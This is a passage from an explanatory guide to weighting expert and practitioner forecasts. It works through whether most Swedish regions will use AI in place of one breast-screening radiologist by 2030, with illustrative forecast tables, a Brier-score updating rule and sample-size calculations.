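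Impact forecasts involve conditional questions, on which AI forecasters are weaker. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The organiser can check an AI's conditional answer by asking separately for the probability that both events happen and the probability that the condition is met, then dividing the first by the second.

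Generalists and AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, not long before it apparently did. Their forecasts should therefore get little weight on whether a system will work, but much more on how fast hospitals will buy it, because base rates matter most there and practitioners often know only their own region.

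Asking many AI systems doesn't help much. In Wilson's summer results, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Many bots run on the same few models and use the same news, so their mistakes overlap as well. An organiser who consults five good ones should average their answers and treat the result as a single source. If the bots' reasoning relies mainly on the same METR charts that the insiders cited, that source should share the weight given to the insiders.

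## A worked forecast, and how to revise the weights

Breast screening in Sweden is a good subject for a complete forecast because several regions already use AI to read mammograms, the MASAI trial took place there, and anyone can check the outcome by asking the people who run the programmes. The question is whether, by the end of 2030, more than half of Sweden's breast-screening programmes will routinely use AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each scan.

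### Where Sweden stands

Sweden's 21 regions are responsible for every part of breast screening and invite nearly a million women a year, according to Socialstyrelsen, the National Board of Health and Welfare. If each region counts as one programme, more than half of programmes means at least 11.

Värmland has used AI since 2022 and has a single radiologist read each scan with a low risk of cancer (*Region Värmland*, by Sectra, a company that supplies the system). In 2023, Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm adopted a simpler arrangement, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every scan (Lund, *The AI frenzy in healthcare*, 2026). The regional cancer centres' joint body reported in March 2026 that all four northern regions had introduced AI to review mammograms (RCC i samverkan, *Finansierade förbättringsprojekt 2025*, 2026).

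Sjödin (2025), in *AI-stöd vid Mammografi*, listed Skåne and Halland among the regions that would introduce AI, and the cancer centre for the three south-eastern regions is preparing to do so. *The Use of AI to Safely Reduce the Workload in Breast Cancer* (BiotechHunter) reports that one of these three, Östergötland, finished a study in March 2025 that used AI to sort the scans of 60,000 women by risk. Five regions using AI, two with plans, three preparing and one with a single hospital make 11, the number needed. Other regions may also introduce AI, since every regional cancer centre has paid for AI support in mammography (RCC i samverkan's *Jämlik och effektiv cancervård med kortare väntetider*).

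The rules already make this possible. Lund reports that a growing number of mammography products are approved for use in healthcare. In 2024 Skåne's council on medical methods decided that AI and one radiologist may read screening scans, provided that the region follows up the results (Region Skåne's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024)). It gave the change a priority of 6 on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 10 (least urgent). The council did not yet know how AI affected the number of cancers that appear between screenings, but results from the Swedish trial have since largely settled this. In a separate opinion, Region Skåne (2024) allowed AI to be the sole first reader only in research.

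So the question is still open, but the count depends on which regions qualify. Värmland would not count if AI had to replace a radiologist on every scan. A more useful rule is that a region counts if, outside a research study, most of its screening scans are read by at most one radiologist because AI has replaced the other. A region that briefly goes back to two radiologists while it checks a new version of the software should still count.

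RCC i samverkan does not specify how many radiologists still read each scan in the northern regions. AI may have replaced one of them, or it may only mark suspicious areas for both. If all four northern regions qualify, a logistic curve from one region at the end of 2022 to five at the end of 2025 reaches about 18 by the end of 2030. If only one qualifies, the curve has two regions at the end of 2025 and reaches about six. Neither figure is very reliable with so few regions, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the organiser should ask the four regions how they read scans before collecting any forecasts.

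### What the two groups say

The forecasts in the table are invented to illustrate the method. The insiders are people who build and evaluate AI for reading scans, and the practitioners are breast radiologists, screening managers and regional officials.

| Step | Question | Insiders | Practitioners | Weight on insiders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Will follow-up in Swedish regions by the end of 2028 show that one radiologist with AI finds at least as many cancers as two, without more false alarms? | 97% | 85% | 80% | 94.6% |
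| Allowed | If so, will at least 11 regions have approved the change by the end of 2029? | 85% | 60% | 25% | 66.3% |
| In routine use | If so, will at least 11 regions be working this way at the end of 2030? | 80% | 40% | 20% | 48% |
| All three | | 66% | 20% | | 30% |

The table gives insiders most of the weight on whether the system works and practitioners most of the weight on approval and use. For example, the combined forecast for approval is 0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 60%, or 66.3%. Multiplying the three combined forecasts gives 30%, compared with 43% from simply averaging the groups' totals of 66% and 20%.

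Averaging step by step, still with equal weights, lowers the forecast from 43% to 40% (0.91 × 0.725 × 0.60). Giving the practitioners more weight on approval and use lowers it another ten points, to 30%.

### Why the groups disagree

The insiders' overall forecast is 3.2 times the practitioners'. Their estimates are 1.14 times as high for whether AI is good enough, 1.42 times as high for approval and twice as high for routine use, which multiply to 3.2. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether hospitals will routinely use a system that works and is approved.

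An insider can point to the shortage of radiologists. Bröstcancerförbundet (2020), a breast cancer patients' organisation, found an acute shortage of breast radiologists in nearly all regions and expected it to get worse. Värmland chose AI mainly because of the shortage. At St Göran, the change freed up radiologists' time, and the hospital now offers appointments within two weeks. Nordic Life Science's *AI*, an article about the Swedish trial, describes connecting the software to existing IT systems as technically straightforward.

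A practitioner can answer that the same shortage leaves nobody with time to introduce AI. Karin Dembrower, the radiologist who led the study at St Göran, told Lund that this lack of time is a major barrier. Technically straightforward work also gets delayed. The south-eastern cancer centre reports that IT work on several of its projects has dragged on. The centre for seven regions in central Sweden reports that some IT departments were too busy installing new records systems to help with its projects, and that buying equipment often took a long time.

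Cost savings are a weaker argument for AI than an insider might expect. Region Skåne compared the cost of AI and one radiologist with the cost of two radiologists under several assumptions, and AI saved money under none of them. A radiologist spends so little time on each scan that the software costs more than the reading it replaces. The calculation dates from 2024 and prices may have fallen since, but at those prices a region has to want the radiologist's time for other work to justify buying the software.

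The evidence on approval is closer to the insiders' view. Skåne has accepted the method, and Värmland and St Göran adopted it without waiting for a national recommendation. Socialstyrelsen last updated its advice in 2023, when it described AI as a possible future development. The practitioners' doubts have some basis too. AI Sweden's *Responsible Use of AI in breast cancer screening* lists legal uncertainty, poor coordination and too little national guidance among the barriers. AI Sweden, a state-funded centre that promotes the use of AI, worked with Socialstyrelsen and Region Örebro County on a project to address these barriers. By June 2026 the project had produced seven principles and four proposals, but it had also found gaps that nobody is clearly responsible for, including inadequate follow-up (Vinnova's *Responsible use of AI*).

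Reaching 11 regions also requires the slower ones to act. AI Sweden's *New report* (2025) found that the five most active regions accounted for more than 60% of AI projects in Swedish healthcare. Lund reports that only 13% of these projects were part of routine care in spring 2025. Mammography is ahead of most other uses, so 13% is too low a base rate for it, but the figure is still a reason to doubt that a listed plan will become routine use within a few years.

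### Changing the weights

The organiser can see how much each weight matters by moving it from zero to 100% while leaving the other two alone.

| Weight that changes | All on practitioners | As set | All on insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | 27% | 30% | 31% |
| Allowed | 27% | 30% | 39% |
| In routine use | 25% | 30% | 50% |

How the weight is split between the two groups on whether AI is good enough hardly matters, because they nearly agree. Someone who finds the insiders more convincing on approval could reasonably raise the forecast to between 30% and 39%. The weight on routine use matters most, and putting it entirely on the insiders gives a forecast of about 50%. The cautious rule from the previous section, which gives two-thirds of the weight at each step to the better-placed group and one-third to the other, gives 34%.

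The organiser also has more to learn about some steps than others. If everyone became certain that AI is good enough, the forecast would rise from 30% to 32%. Certainty of approval alone would raise it to 45%, and certainty of routine use once approved would raise it to 63%. The organiser would therefore learn much less about this question from another accuracy trial than from a list of contracts.

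The most useful evidence is the number of regions where one radiologist already reads most scans, followed by the number that have signed a contract, set aside a budget and named someone to run the project. If all four northern regions qualify, six more are needed, and these could come from the regions with plans or preparations under way. Both groups should then raise their forecasts for routine use. If none of the four qualifies, Sweden has only one qualifying region and part of another, and even the practitioners' 40% looks too high.

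### Choosing early indicators

The final answer is four years away, so the organiser needs questions that resolve sooner. A good indicator has a clear answer within a year or two and bears directly on one step, and the two groups should disagree about it. These would do for Sweden:

| Step | Early indicator |
|---|---|
| Good enough | In regions that have dropped the second radiologist, will the share of screened women found to have cancer in 2027 be at least as high as before the change, with no more false alarms? |
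| Allowed | Will Socialstyrelsen's next recommendation on breast screening accept AI with one radiologist? Will three more regions formally approve it by the end of 2027? |
| In routine use | Will Halland be working this way by the end of 2027? Will a south-eastern region sign a contract by the middle of 2027? |

The accuracy indicator needs data from many women. Healthcare in Europe reports that two radiologists found 250 cancers among 55,581 women in the St Göran study, or 4.5 per thousand. At that rate, a region that screens 10,000 women a year would expect to find about 45 cancers, and chance would typically shift that number by about seven either way. One small region's result for one year is therefore almost useless for detecting a 5% change in accuracy, so the organiser should combine results across regions.

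Each group should get a separate Brier score for each step. A conditional question counts only if its condition came true. If AI turned out not to be good enough, predictions of what regions would do with a good enough system should not affect anyone's score.

### A rule for shifting the weights

The organiser should write down the rule before the first indicator resolves. A simple one keeps a running total, S, for each step. After each question, add the insiders' Brier score and subtract the practitioners'. S rises when the insiders do worse. The weights follow from

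insiders' weight ÷ practitioners' weight = starting ratio × e^(−S ÷ 2)

Suppose the insiders gave a 70% chance that Halland would be working with one radiologist by the end of 2027, and the practitioners gave 30%. If Halland hasn't made the change by then, the insiders score 0.49 and the practitioners 0.09, so S is 0.40. The ratio of insider to practitioner weight for routine use then falls from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 0.25 × e^(−0.2), or 0.205, which lowers the insiders' weight from 20% to 17%. If Halland does make the change, their weight rises to about 23%.

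Dividing S by two limits how much any one result can change the weights. Even if both groups were certain but only the practitioners were right, the insiders' weight would fall from 20% to just 13%. A larger divisor would make the weights move more slowly, which makes sense when chance affects many of the results. When several indicators depend on one event, such as a national recommendation, the organiser should average their score differences and add the average to S as a single question.

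Changing the weights usually moves the combined forecast less than updating the groups' own forecasts does. Moving the insiders' weight from 20% to 17% lowers the combined forecast only from 30% to 29%. But Halland's delay is also evidence about the other regions, so both groups should answer the question about routine use again. If each group cuts its forecast by a quarter, to 60% for insiders and 30% for practitioners, the combined forecast falls to 22%.

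### How long a record has to be

The rule moves the weights a little after each result, long before anyone could prove that one group is better. Proof takes a long record. Let d be the true difference between two groups' average Brier scores, and s the standard deviation of the difference from question to question. The number of independent questions needed for a difference of d to be just statistically significant at the usual 5% level is

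n = (1.96 × s ÷ d)²

With d = 0.03 and s = 0.2, this is 13.07², or about 170 questions. The standard deviation would be 0.2 if the groups' forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points on events that happen half the time.

Even with 170 questions, the organiser has only an even chance of detecting the difference, because luck will make the measured gap smaller than 0.03 about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, replace 1.96 with 2.80 (1.96 + 0.84):

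n = (2.80 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 350

Larger differences need far fewer questions.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions for bare significance | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | about 170 | about 350 |
| 0.05 | about 60 | about 125 |
| 0.10 | about 15 | about 30 |

The totals of 170 and 350 are for independent questions, and each step needs its own record. Questions about whether each of the 21 regions will adopt AI by 2028 are correlated, because the regions read the same studies and wait for the same national advice. If the correlation between the score differences is 0.3, the formula for correlated forecasters gives 21 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.3) = 3, so the 21 questions are worth three independent ones. At ten independent questions a year for a step, collecting 170 would take 17 years and collecting 350 would take 35, long after the forecast has resolved.

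### What to do with a short record

With ten or twenty results, it is best to keep the weights close to their starting values and let the updating rule move them. If the insiders really do score 0.03 worse per question, the rule takes about 46 questions to halve the ratio of their weight to the practitioners', so a run of bad luck won't shift the weights much.

The organiser can also learn more from each result by asking for quantities instead of yes-or-no answers. Whether Halland has changed its method by 2027 has two possible answers, but the share of its scans that only one radiologist reads could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the true share is 55%, a forecast of 60% is clearly better than one of 20%, but the two might have received the same score on a yes-or-no question. Forecasts of quantities also reveal bias sooner. Suppose the insiders' forecasts are too high for all eight of eight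 independent quantities. By chance alone, all eight errors would fall on the same side, high or low, only once in 128 times.

Other countries can supply similar questions. In Australia, BreastScreen NSW is replacing one of the first two readers with software for all first-time screening mammograms, after a staged rollout in which callbacks fell by 20% (Rough (2026), in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*). An organiser could have asked both groups to forecast that decision, and can still ask them about the next stage. Results from abroad deserve less weight than Swedish ones because payment, staffing and rules differ.

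When the record is too short to choose between reasonable weights, the organiser should report the range of forecasts those weights produce. "About 30%, and between 25% and 50% depending on whom you trust about routine use" is more useful than 30% alone to a regional planner deciding how many radiologists to train. The planner might act the same way at either end of that range. If the decision would change, evidence about whose judgement of routine use is more reliable is worth collecting.

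### Old results and new models

A record can also be long but out of date. Results at St Göran have gradually improved since the hospital introduced AI, although the software works as it did at the start. The radiologists changed how they used it. At first they were surprised when it marked areas where they could see nothing wrong, but they later learned to give its warnings more weight. A forecaster who scored the method after its first year would have underestimated it.

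A new version can invalidate the earlier record. When the hospital upgraded the software, and again when it replaced its mammography machines, two radiologists checked every scan until staff judged the AI ready to use again. They knew that good results with one version and one set of machines didn't guarantee good results with the next.

The problem is worse for general-purpose AI models, which AI companies replace several times a year. By the time the slowdown in METR's first trial was widely known, many software developers were using much more capable tools. A practitioner who correctly predicted that the early-2025 tools would disappoint would get the same score whether the cause was weak models or something that might also hold back the next tools, such as messy old code.

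The organiser should record which version of the system each result concerns and ask forecasters for their reasons, so that nobody gains weight in the next forecast for being right about an obstacle that no longer exists. The updating rule can also give old results less weight. Every January, the organiser could halve S for whether the system is good enough, because models change quickly, and cut it by a fifth for approval and routine use, because hospitals and regulators change slowly. The weights then move back towards their starting values unless new results support the change. The sizes of these cuts are judgments, and the organiser should fix them in advance along with the rest of the rule.

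### Faults to look for in someone else's forecast

- The outcome has no threshold, date or source, or nobody has checked how many places already meet it.
- The forecast averages answers to different questions, such as when AI will be able to do a job and when employers will use it.
- People forecast the later steps without assuming the earlier ones, so their doubts about the technology count twice.
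- The same group answered every step, or each group's weight depends on how many of its members replied.
- Fifty people who relied on the same chart count as fifty sources.
- The organiser chose the weights after seeing the answers, or calculated precise weights from a handful of results.
- The final range assumes that a forecaster who is too optimistic about one step is no more likely to be too optimistic about the next.
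- The evidence comes from an older version of the system, or from a test in which people used it differently.
- Nothing resolves before the final date, so nobody will find out that the forecast is going wrong in time to change it.
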